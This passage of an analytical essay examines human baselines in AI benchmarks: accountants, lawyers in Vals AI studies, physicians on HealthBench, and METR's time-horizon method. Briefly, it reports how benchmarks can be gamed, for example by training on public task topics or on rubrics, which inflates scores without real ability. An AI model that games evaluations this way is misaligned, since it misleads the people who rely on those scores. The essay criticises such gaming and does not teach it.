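*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a separate test despite the similar name, had models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. The 77% would probably be lower if each researcher had worked alone, because they discussed their disagreements before settling on their scores. Since the researchers' preferences serve as the correct answers, a model with better judgment than theirs would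 lose points for disagreeing with them.

### The average professional or the best one

The accountants' baseline is an average, while TasteVal's is the best attempt on each task. A best-attempt baseline is harder to beat, even when the people are equally skilled.

Suppose an expert's attempt at a task scores either 40 or 80, with equal probability. The average is 60. If two experts try, the better score is 40 only when both do badly, which happens a quarter of the time. The expected best score is therefore

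0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 80 = 70.

Taking the best score from three experts raises the baseline to 75. A model that scores 65 would score above the average expert but below the best of two. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of two attempts is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of three is 0.85 above.

TasteVal gave each task to an average of three experts and compared the best of them with a model's average over six runs. This means a typical run of Opus 5.5 did better than the best of about three experts. Every model's multiplier would have been higher if the baseline had been the average expert.

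Claude's 100%, the latest result, is above both the accountants' average score and their best attempt, which scored about 90%. The choice between these baselines does change when AI overtook the accountants. AI passed their average in spring 2025 with o3, but GPT-5 scored 69% later that year, still below their best attempt.

The best attempt has a disadvantage as a standard because it depends on how many people try. A study that recruits ten experts per task will get a higher best score than one that recruits two, even if both recruit from the same group. A report should therefore give the average score, the best score and the number of attempts.

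### How test conditions change a human score

Test conditions can change a human score as much as the choice of people. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a much simpler task, answering questions about pictures. Participants who saw a picture for 80 milliseconds and then read the question got 67% right, while those who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked got 81%. Of the 20 models that answered the same questions, 13 beat the first group but only 6 beat the second.

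Most published baselines come with too little detail for a reader to notice a problem like this. Kang and colleagues checked 101 papers that introduced tests of this type. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without reporting how many people took part. Only one mentioned a time limit. Baselines in professional benchmarks may be better or worse documented, but an accountant's score surely depends on the test conditions at least as much as a judgment made from a glance at a picture does.

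*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks who the participants were and what the study did to get good work from them. TasteVal paid its experts to prepare, gave them days to work and reported how they spent their budgets. Barton's summary of the accountants study, which links to a full paper, describes the participants, their scores and the missing office context, but not their pay, preparation or time limit. Effort could matter a great deal, because an accountant who stops after half an hour may have missed details that a second look at the files would have revealed, and each missed detail lowers the score sharply on these tasks.

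More time would probably have helped the accountants more than the AI researchers. When Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated their results with every run cut off early, Opus 5.5's multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 for all cutoffs of 10 hours or more. They also found no clear sign that the experts would overtake the models in runs longer than 40 hours.

Human baselines also depend on the tools people are given. The accountants had no AI, so their 37% is the score of unassisted professionals, though accountants increasingly work with AI. The researchers had an AI coder, so TasteVal's baseline already combines human judgment with AI labor, and a better or worse coder could change the multipliers. In Kang and colleagues' study, people who could not zoom in scored only 61% on a test of small details in large pictures, where random guessing would score 50%. The test's makers had reported 99% for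 humans. The two figures come from different selections of questions and different answer formats, but being unable to zoom in probably explains part of the gap.

The only disadvantage TasteVal's human experts may still have had was a lack of practice. Their best runs had 5.6 experiment descriptions rejected on average, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5, usually because the description was too vague. Rejections became 69% less common between the first and last 10 hours of computation, so the experts were evidently still learning how to instruct the coding agent. The effect was limited because rejected descriptions used none of the computing budget and no expert ran out of time, but the same people might have done somewhat better on a second task.

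Most of these choices make TasteVal's baseline harder to beat than the accountants study's. The accountants study shows that Claude does better than a typical CPA working alone on an unfamiliar company's files. TasteVal covers a narrower activity but supports a stronger claim, that a typical run of Claude does better than well-prepared specialists at their best.

### Tasks that may be too hard for one person

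Barton suggests another reason for the accountants' low scores. As models improve, benchmark makers have to write harder tasks to make them fail. Some tasks now take a group of experts tens of hours to build, and he argues that one person couldn't complete them without similar time and help. He gives the accounting tasks as an example. Mercor hires professionals to train AI models (Fortune, 2026), so it has a commercial interest in demand for difficult expert-written tasks.

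The time a task takes to build is weak evidence of how hard it is to solve, since a crossword can take days to write and an hour to finish. One of the accountants, working alone on an unfamiliar set of files, scored about 90% on an attempt. Benchek and colleagues also say that experts solved every task in the full benchmark, including those that were not simplified. These experts had an unfair advantage because they knew where the traps were, but their solutions show that people can do the work. The study supports a weaker claim, that few accountants can do these tasks well alone in a few hours.

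A pair of accountants might do far better than one. In the earlier example, an accountant who got each of ten details right 90% of the time produced the correct figure 35% of the time. Suppose two such accountants work separately, then compare notes and settle on the right answer for each detail whenever at least one of them has it. If their mistakes are independent, both get a given detail wrong only 1% of the time, so they produce the correct figure 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% of the time. The labor cost doubles, but the number of correct figures rises 2.6-fold, so each correct figure costs less. Real colleagues would share some blind spots, and comparing notes takes time, but a baseline of single accountants could still greatly understate what an accounting department can do with the same files.

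The natural baseline for tasks like these is therefore a team with a stated budget. Measuring a team would cost more, but a company deciding whether to use AI for its month-end close would compare the AI with its accounting department.

If even a team can't do a task, Barton thinks benchmarks should measure what AI makes newly possible. He compares this with cars, which are useful because they go faster than anyone can run. A speedometer can measure a car's speed without a runner for comparison, but professional tasks usually have no such instrument. Their answer keys come from people, and when qualified people attempt a task and disagree with the key, they sometimes reveal a mistake in it. If no one can do the task, those mistakes are harder to find, and a model that gives a better answer than the key will lose points. *STREAM (ChemBio)* allows tests without a human baseline, but asks developers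 to explain why one isn't feasible and to offer another point of comparison.

TasteVal avoids the problem of the answer key because its scores come from measurements, such as how well a trained model predicts unseen text, so they can keep rising after models surpass every human. Jaffe and Sherburn compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5 instead of directly with the experts, then convert the result into a comparison with the experts. If Opus 5 needed half as much computation as the best expert, and a new model needed half as much as Opus 5, the new model's multiplier would be 4.

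The conversion assumes that the ratio between Opus 5 and the experts is the same at every score, including scores that no expert reached. The ratio differed by a factor of up to nine between tasks, although the method estimates it separately for each task. A multiplier of 4 would therefore be reasonable for comparing the new model with other models, but it would not mean that a person could match the new model's best work by running experiments for four times as long.

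## Lawyers and physicians graded on the same rubrics as the models

The accountants' rubrics mostly checked whether a figure was right. In law and medicine, rubrics more often list the points a good answer should contain, so a correct answer can lose marks for being short. Lawyers and physicians have both scored below AI tools on such rubrics. Some of the gap comes from mistakes and some from brevity, and it's often hard to tell how much comes from each.

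### Seven tasks from law firms

In February 2025 the evaluation company Vals AI compared four legal AI products with human lawyers in its *Vals Legal AI Report*. Eight law firms supplied questions typical of their work, along with the documents, an ideal answer and the points a correct answer must include. The 240 questions covered seven tasks. Vals AI published a sample and kept the rest private, although the questions passed through the vendors' systems during the test.

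Cognia Law, a legal services company, recruited what Vals AI calls "average" independent lawyers. The lawyers received the questions as an ordinary client assignment and didn't know they were part of a study. They had two weeks, worked without generative AI, and reported how long each answer took. The result is therefore a baseline of normal effort, whereas TasteVal's came from well-prepared specialists at their best.

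An automated judge marked every answer one criterion at a time, and Vals AI then reviewed the failing marks. The table shows the share of criteria met on each task. For data extraction, each question counts equally.

| Task | Questions | Lawyers | Average AI tool | Best AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing documents | 20 | 50.3% | 67.7% | 77.2% (CoCounsel) |
| Answering questions about a document | 30 | 70.1% | 82.8% | 94.8% (Harvey) |
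| Analyzing court transcripts | 30 | 53.7% | 71.3% | 77.8% (Harvey) |
| Extracting data | 30 | 71.1% | 70.4% | 75.1% (Harvey) |
| Writing chronologies | 10 | 80.2% | 75.0% | 80.2% (Harvey) |
| Redlining (amending contracts and reviewing changes) | 20 | 79.7% | 59.3% | 65.0% (Harvey) |
| Researching company filings | 100 | 70.1% | 55.2% | 55.2% (Oliver) |

The lawyers' scores have standard errors of 3 to 7 points. Harvey's 4-point lead in data extraction could therefore be due to chance, but the leads of 24 points or more in the first three rows are too large to be. The lawyers were clearly ahead in the last two rows.

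The lawyers' lead in redlining was probably larger than the table shows. Vals AI gives Harvey's score as 65.0% in its results table but 59.4% in its text. Meeting 41 of the task's 69 criteria gives 59.4%, but no whole number of criteria gives 65.0%.

### Why the lawyers led on some tasks and trailed on others

The test set-up partly explains the lawyers' leads in both redlining and research. One redlining question used a PDF of a contract with a single new clause marked. The lawyers found it easily, but Vincent AI couldn't tell the new text from the old, and Harvey listed many changes that no one had made. Vals AI had tested both products through their general assistants instead of their dedicated redlining features. In the research task, the lawyers could use Google and the search page of EDGAR, the US securities regulator's database of company filings, while the AI tools may not have had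 access to every type of filing.

The tools also had a weakness in legal drafting that the set-up doesn't explain. When a question asked for several changes to one contract clause, they usually pasted in standard language instead of adapting the clause. These products ran on models from 2024 or earlier, so newer models may well no longer have this weakness.

Vals AI attributes much of the difference, where the lawyers trailed, to their short answers. One question was whether a contract could be terminated for cause or breach. The lawyers correctly said yes but left out that the other side sometimes had a period to fix the problem first. All the AI tools mentioned this period. The omission matters because a client who ends a contract without allowing that period could be in breach.

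The human respondents lost other marks through plain errors. When asked how many lawyers represented Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, at a deposition, they counted three from the list on page 2. Only Vincent AI found all five, including two lawyers for the company who, as page 14 shows, were also acting for her.

The lawyers averaged 39 minutes per answer on the three tasks that every product attempted. The documents included a rule of over 100 pages and a 167-page chapter of guidance on religious discrimination. That is too little time to read them closely, so the lawyers probably searched for the relevant parts, as they might for a client paying by the hour. The AI tools took between 29 seconds and about six minutes. More time would probably have raised the lawyers' scores, but it would also have increased the cost of their work.

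In response to the worry about brevity, Vals AI says each firm should decide which kind of answer it wants. It found a link between length and score on some tasks, though CoCounsel did best on summaries even though many of its summaries were short. Vals AI also suggests that the lawyers were terse because they lacked the context a client would normally give, such as who would read the answer and why.

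### Legal research with human graders

A second study used people instead of an automated judge to grade the answers. For Vals AI's *VLAIR* (October 2025), a US law firm supplied lawyers experienced in legal research. They answered 200 questions about US law, again within two weeks, using any tools except generative AI. The lawyers were compared with ChatGPT and three specialist tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. The vendors did not see the questions in advance.

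At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who had written it. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and clarity and presentation for 10%. The lawyers scored 69% overall and the AI products between 74% and 78%. Every AI product beat the lawyers on each of the three criteria. On accuracy, the lawyers scored 71%, according to Alexi, whose product scored 80%.

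The lead is smaller than one of the study's other figures suggests. Vals AI reports that the AI products beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers won by 9 points on average where they were ahead. Those margins would put AI ahead by

0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9 = 21 points,

but the overall lead was only 5 to 9. The 31 points may compare the lawyers with the best AI answer to each question instead of the average one.

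The lawyers did better than AI on four of the ten types of question. One question asked whether California law offers certain remedies "if a sponsor sells through an unlicensed broker". The lawyers recognized this as a question about selling securities and scored 100%. Some of the AI products took it to be about real estate, and their scores ranged from 3% to 80%. The lawyers trailed the AI products most when their answers lacked detail. On whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofits, the lawyers scored 18% because they barely explained the exceptions and cited a weak case.

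Using human graders removed the risk that an AI judge would prefer AI writing, but long answers still had an advantage. Graders were instructed to take a point off accuracy if an answer reached the right conclusion but omitted information in the reference answer, unless the omission was minor. They could also mark down a long-winded answer, but only on the criterion worth 10%. Vals AI acknowledges that the lawyers gave more succinct and "(arguably) commercially-focused" answers and lost points for it. The lawyers also received fewer zeros than the AI products, which fits that explanation because people who understood a question but answered it briefly would often get partial credit.

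### Vendors who chose their tasks or withdrew

Vendors chose which tasks to enter and could withdraw before publication. In the first study, LexisNexis withdrew from three tasks after Vals AI had written the report. Harvey withdrew from the task on researching company filings, and vLex, which makes Vincent AI, withdrew from the chronology task. The largest legal research companies are missing from the second study. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reported that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not enter, and that vLex entered but withdrew before publication.

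Withdrawals can make AI tools look better on average. Suppose three tools score 80%, 70% and 50% on a task where lawyers score 70%. The tools average 67%, below the lawyers, but if the weakest tool withdraws, the average rises to 75%, above the lawyers. A withdrawal can never raise the best score, so withdrawals don't undermine the finding that at least one product beat the lawyers on a task. The averages in the table, however, may be too high.

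Vals AI also says that at least one of the companies it tested is a customer. This gives it a reason to please vendors, although the law firms wrote the questions and the second study's graders worked blind.

The second study measured lawyers again, but on different questions, so comparing the two baselines doesn't show whether lawyers or AI improved in between. The AI products in the second study answered in July 2025, so its results are also out of date as a measure of current models.

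### Physicians writing alone and physicians editing AI

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, tests how well models answer health questions in a chat. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped write 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 grading criteria. GPT-4.1 grades the answers, and OpenAI found that it agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other.

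OpenAI also had some physicians write replies on their own and gave others replies from AI models, which they could edit and improve. The AI replies came first from September 2024 models and later from April 2025 models.

Physicians writing alone scored lowest. Those who edited the 2024 models' replies scored higher than the models did by themselves. About seven months later, when physicians edited replies from the 2025 models, o3 and GPT-4.1, their versions were no longer significantly better than the models' own, according to Digital Health Insights.

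Scoring physicians who write alone shows whether they could replace the model, while scoring physicians who edit the model's reply shows whether a patient gains anything from having them check its work. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria, and a model's reply meets six of them while a physician writing alone meets four. The physician scores lower, but if one of those four is a drug interaction that the model missed, the physician can add it to the model's reply and raise the score to seven.

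An editor can always leave a reply unchanged and get the model's score. If the physicians' edits didn't raise the score, they either changed little or lost about as many points as they added. A rubric that rewards exhaustive answers can hide the value of good editing. If the physician in the example also cut two correct but unnecessary statements, each worth a point, the score would fall from seven to five, below the model's six, even though the reply now warned of the drug interaction.

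An average score also gives little weight to rare but serious errors. If 1% of a model's replies each contained a dangerous error that lowered the score by 50 points, a physician who corrected them all would raise the average by only half a point. In the experiment, physicians' edits stopped improving the typical reply, but they may still have been useful for correcting these rare errors.

Medical trials usually test the reverse, whether AI improves the physician's work. *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a plan for a new study, describes two such trials. In one, access to a model did not improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model alone beat them by 16%. The physicians evidently ignored or overruled much of its good advice. In the other, specialists compared heart assessments without knowing which were AI-assisted.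 They preferred the AI-assisted ones 46.7% of the time and those by cardiologists alone 32.7% of the time. HealthBench's editors, by contrast, started from the AI's reply, so its strengths remained unless the editors deleted them.

OpenAI cautioned that physicians do not normally write chat replies to medical questions. In a clinic, they can ask follow-up questions, examine the patient and arrange another visit, but a rubric for a single written reply gives no credit for any of this. The low scores of physicians writing alone are therefore weak evidence about their medical ability.

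### A fairer physician baseline in 2026

In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 chats in which clinicians ask for help with patient care, documentation or medical research. OpenAI measured physicians again for this test, under better conditions. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool for physicians* reports that they answered questions in their own specialty with unlimited time and web access. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the results.

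| Respondent | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

Most ordinary models scored only slightly higher than the physicians, if at all. A version of GPT-5.4 with a clinical search tool had the 15-point lead. This version arguably best matches the physicians' conditions, since they also had web access.

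The choice of cases probably worked against the models. About a third came from physicians who were looking for the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI included the hardest conversations at 3.5 times their normal frequency. Cases that are hard for an AI are not always hard for a specialist, so the models might have had a larger lead on ordinary questions.

The new conditions remove the objection that the physicians were rushed or outside their field. They don't guarantee effort, since a physician with unlimited time may still stop early. The physicians also still reply in a written chat, though advising another clinician in writing is closer to normal practice than chatting with a patient. The score of 43.7 is for physicians working alone, so it doesn't show whether they could have improved on GPT-5.4's answers.

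OpenAI built the test and used it to launch a product. In its defense, it cited outside evaluations that also ranked its models first, and it published the test's data so others could check the results. But developers can train later models on the published data. The original HealthBench is also public, whereas most of the law firms' questions are unpublished.

### How much rubrics reward exhaustive answers

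OpenAI changed the scoring of HealthBench Professional to account for length. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), an independent comparison of 22 models, the benchmark adjusts each reply's score for length before averaging. A model can therefore no longer gain simply by writing more in the hope of meeting another criterion.

Adjusted and unadjusted scores are also easy to confuse. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company NAVER, presents a small medical model that scores 59.18 on HealthBench Professional. That score is unadjusted, so it can't be compared directly with the adjusted 59.0 for GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians.

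NAVER's work also shows how much training on rubrics can raise a score. Its researchers trained an existing model partly on simulated consultations, with rewards for meeting rubric criteria. Without extended reasoning, the model's score on HealthBench Professional rose from 37.92 to 50.20, while its results on four multiple-choice medical tests stayed the same or improved slightly. NAVER's report also cites an experiment in which rubric training raised another model's score from 9.46 to 33.17 on the hard part of HealthBench but lowered its score on a difficult test of medical knowledge from 22.41 to 17.55.

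These models became much better at writing replies that score well on rubrics without learning much more medicine. Some of this is real improvement, since NAVER trained its model to ask about missing information and question mistaken assumptions, as good physicians do. But the physicians in OpenAI's baseline had no comparable practice. If training on rubrics can add 12 points to a model whose medical knowledge barely changes, some coaching might have added several points to the physicians' score of 43.7.

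Automated judges are another possible source of error. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) compared AI judges with clinicians on whether medical chatbots' answers were complete. Clinicians found 77% of the HealthBench answers incomplete, but judges given no examples rated nearly all the answers complete. Examples and more detailed instructions made the judges stricter but hardly better at telling complete answers from incomplete ones. Given one of each, they would have ranked the complete answer higher 49% to 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

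This result is less damaging to HealthBench than it sounds, because the benchmark's judge checks for specific points that physicians have written down, which is much easier than deciding whether an answer is complete in general. The result does show that HealthBench depends heavily on those lists, since the judge can't be relied on to notice when something important is missing from them.

### Newer models against an older baseline

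Models have since moved further ahead of the physicians' score. *InclusionMed* reports newer models' scores in five categories of work, such as diagnosis and treatment planning. GPT-6 Astra scored between 61.4 and 91.2, so its lowest category score is above the 59.0 that ChatGPT for Clinicians scored overall in April. Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 58.4 and 85.2.

*InclusionMed* tested only models, so their scores are still compared with the physicians' 43.7 from April 2026, an average over all specialties. The lack of physician scores by specialty matters most where models are uneven, as in psychiatry, where GPT-6 Astra scored 70.2, Kimi K3 25.4 and Qwen3.8 Max 23.0. The last two look much worse than physicians, but it's impossible to say by how much without a score for psychiatrists on the same cases.

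The original HealthBench has become less useful for comparing models. OpenAI reports that GPT-4o scored 32.0% on it and GPT-5 with extended reasoning scored 67.2%. *InclusionMed* tested eight models on it in 2026 and left it out of its index because the scores no longer separated the models well enough. It kept HealthBench Professional, where the ten highest-ranked models overall still differ by more than 40 points on safety and ethics questions.

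## METR's time horizons: human working time as the measure of difficulty

A score on HealthBench Professional can't be compared with a score on month-end closes, because each depends on its own rubric. METR's time horizons use a more familiar unit, human working time. This makes it easy to follow progress over several years, but every result depends on how well METR knows the human times, and for the longest tasks most of those times are now estimates.

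### From timed people to a time horizon

METR introduced the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check the result. One of the longer tasks, speeding up a Python program by using a graphics processor, takes a specialist about eight hours.

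METR first pays professionals to do each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Each task typically gets about four human attempts. METR drops the failed attempts and uses the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's human time. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the human time is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours.

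A model then attempts each task about six to eight times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR chooses the model's scaffold using a separate set of practice tasks, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

The last step is to fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success, p, from the human time in minutes, t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The number α reflects how well the model does on very short tasks, and β reflects how fast its success rate falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance of success, the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

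Suppose a model has α = 4.2 and β = 0.6. Its horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes, or just over two hours. On a 32-minute task, the right side is 4.2 − 0.6 × 5 = 1.2, which gives a 77% chance of success. On a 512-minute task (about eight and a half hours), the chance is 23%. A user who needs the model to succeed 80% of the time can rely on it only for tasks of up to about 26 minutes.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

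METR also warns that its human times are for people new to a project, such as freelancers or recent hires. An engineer who already knows the code might finish a task rated at two hours in much less time.

### Three estimates of the trend

The original study found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, a 3.3-fold increase per year. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. The table shows five of them. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), by a METR researcher.

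| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

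(METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026, so its later figures for the first five models may differ.)

With the new tasks, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raised the growth rate from 4.6-fold per year to 6.9-fold. Much of the change came from revised estimates for models that METR had already tested. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The estimated speed of the trend therefore depends partly on which tasks METR includes.

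Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the third estimate in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, or increases tenfold a year, and that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

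In January 2026, Cotra expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she had raised her guess to more than 100 hours. If a work week is 40 hours, the November result is well above her first forecast and well below her second.

### What happens when the long tasks run out

Claude Opus 4.6's interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because there are too few tasks that are hard for the model. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks in the set that should take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably.

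A rough calculation shows how wide the interval can be with so few tasks. Suppose a model solves half of 19 tasks that each take people about 16 hours. The standard error of its success rate is about 11 percentage points, so the true rate could be from about 28% to 72%. With the slope from the earlier example, β = 0.6, that range corresponds to a horizon between 5 and 49 hours.

More precise estimates require more long tasks. Running the model more often on the same 19 tasks would help little, because repeated attempts at a task tend to end the same way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that a model's attempts at a task all passed or all failed in 83% of cases. If the attempts had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%.

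The ranking of models is more certain than their intervals suggest. The intervals for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 overlap, and the lower end for Opus 4.6 is about equal to the central estimate for Opus 4.5. But METR tested both models on largely the same tasks, so an unusually easy set would have raised both scores. The data are therefore good evidence that Opus 4.6 is better, though only weak evidence of the size of the difference.

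In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Adding longer tasks can postpone this problem, but if horizons keep doubling every few months, each new group of tasks will also become too easy.

METR already had few tasks in the range that mattered in 2025. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks took people between one and four hours, and that their topics were public. A developer could so train a model on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to distort the result. If METR estimated the horizon from those 14 tasks alone, solving nine instead of seven would almost double it. The real effect would be smaller because METR fits the curve to all the tasks.

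### Measured times and estimated ones

Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the human times in Time Horizon 1.1 (about 66 of 228 tasks) are expert estimates, used because METR had no valid measurement. The share is 84% (26 of 31) for tasks of eight hours or more and 20% (about 40 of 197) for shorter tasks.

The expansion made this imbalance worse. In the original set, 6 of the 14 long tasks had measured human times, compared with 5 of 31 in the larger set. According to Faisal, most human times in the November 2026 set are estimates.

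An error that changes all human times by the same factor would not change the doubling time. If every task took people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon would double, and the ratio between any two models' horizons would stay the same.

An error that affects only the long tasks would change the estimated doubling time. Suppose the horizon appears to rise from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months, which is four doublings of four months each. If the short times are correct but the experts' estimates for the long tasks are twice too high, the true rise is from 1 hour to 8, which is three doublings of more than five months each. This kind of error is a serious possibility because METR measured most of the short times and estimated most of the long ones. The estimates could also be too low, since an expert who already knows the solution may underestimate how long someone else would need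 to find it. In that case, progress has been faster than the chart shows.

### How good were the people METR timed?

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much uncertainty in the human times matters by treating each time as an estimate and trying several ways of calculating it. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons were much less stable. A consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

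METR leaves out failed attempts, which is one source of error. Suppose two people finish a task in two and three hours, while two others give up after six. METR's human time would be about 2.4 hours, even though the other two worked more than twice that long without finishing. In the reanalysis, accounting for failures raised the horizons by 28–47%. This adjustment may be too large if people gave up for reasons unrelated to difficulty, such as boredom or a better-paid job elsewhere.

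The reanalysis could not test whether METR had assigned stronger professionals to the harder tasks. If METR did, its measured times for long tasks would be shorter than a typical professional needs, and its estimated trend would be slower than the real one.

The failures also raise the question of why METR uses a 50% success rate. The people it timed often failed on long tasks, so a model could fail more than half the time and still do better than they did. Another reanalysis fitted the same kind of curve to the humans' success rates and looked for the task length at which humans became more reliable than the model. That length was about 4.5 hours for GPT-5, roughly twice the 50% horizon METR then gave it, and 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, for Claude Opus 4.5.

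The analyst warned against taking that figure literally, and the mathematics shows why. If the model's curve has the values α and β and the human curve has α_h and β_h, they cross where

log₂ t = (α − α_h) / (β − β_h).

When the two slopes are nearly equal, the denominator is close to zero, so a small change in it greatly changes where the curves cross. If α is larger than α_h by 1 and the slopes differ by 0.1, the curves cross at 2¹⁰ minutes, or about 17 hours. If the slopes differ by 0.05 instead, they cross at 2²⁰ minutes, or about two years.

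The result is also extremely sensitive to the quality of the human baseline. The fitted human success rate on METR's longest tasks was only 22%, and the participants had limited incentive to persist. No one has checked whether better-paid people would succeed more often. If they succeeded about twice as often on those tasks, Opus 4.5's crossing point, the task length beyond which it falls behind professionals, would drop from 444 billion minutes (far longer than any task METR tested) to 35.9 minutes.

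The analyst's forecast of when models would overtake humans at every task length was less sensitive to the baseline, moving only from early to late 2026 with the stronger one. But the forecast extends a fast-rising trend, and a few more months of such a trend can make up for a large error in the starting point.

Paying people for success and giving them enough time to recover from a mistake would do more to resolve this dispute than further analysis of the existing data. TasteVal came closer to these conditions.

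### A range where longer tasks are hardly harder

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the results of 26 models by fitting a flexible curve to the relationship between time and difficulty. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and the curve was close to METR's straight line elsewhere. The flexible curve predicted results on tasks not used to fit it better than METR's type of curve did, on all twelve measures they tried.

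In the flat range, a small improvement can produce a large jump in the horizon. If 4-minute and 15-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, a model that completes half of the 4-minute tasks needs to improve only slightly to complete half of the 15-minute tasks, which almost quadruples its horizon. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that moving from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

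The horizon's growth in 2023 and 2024 is therefore weaker evidence of progress than its later growth from one hour to twelve, which is outside the flat range. Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon in the table doubled about four times, from 3.5 minutes to an hour, but about three of those doublings were below 30 minutes, where doubling the horizon required relatively little improvement.

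Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it to human time, the result looked almost the same as METR's chart. The chart may therefore be a good record of how models' general ability on these tasks has grown, but its labels in minutes and hours may be misleading in places.

The finding is a bigger problem for forecasts. METR's data cover tasks of up to about 30 hours, and another flat range, or a steep one, could lie beyond that. A flat range would make horizons jump from weeks to months with little change in what models can do, while a steep one would make them stall even if models kept improving at the same rate.

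Human time is also a poor guide to difficulty in some other kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study that found human time only weakly related to AI success at understanding videos, and a 2026 study that found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. The method fails on the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index as well.

### Tasks that need judgment

The November 2026 update included a few tasks whose answers no program can check. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged whether the designs were usable. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

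Models are improving on the first of these tasks. METR rated designs from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar" and those from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar". A borderline design could still need too much work to be worth using, which may explain how both findings can be true. METR also set the bar itself, and many human researchers might not reach it on a first attempt. The philosophy task gives clearer evidence that models trail people, because it compares the two directly.

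Two or three such tasks are too few to show a trend, and a time horizon would be hard to define for them anyway. A researcher might take a week to design an evaluation, but the week measures the task's difficulty only if the design is good, and experts may disagree about whether it is.

Data from real work also suggest that METR's horizons overstate the length of tasks AI can complete in ordinary use. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared them with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models were roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

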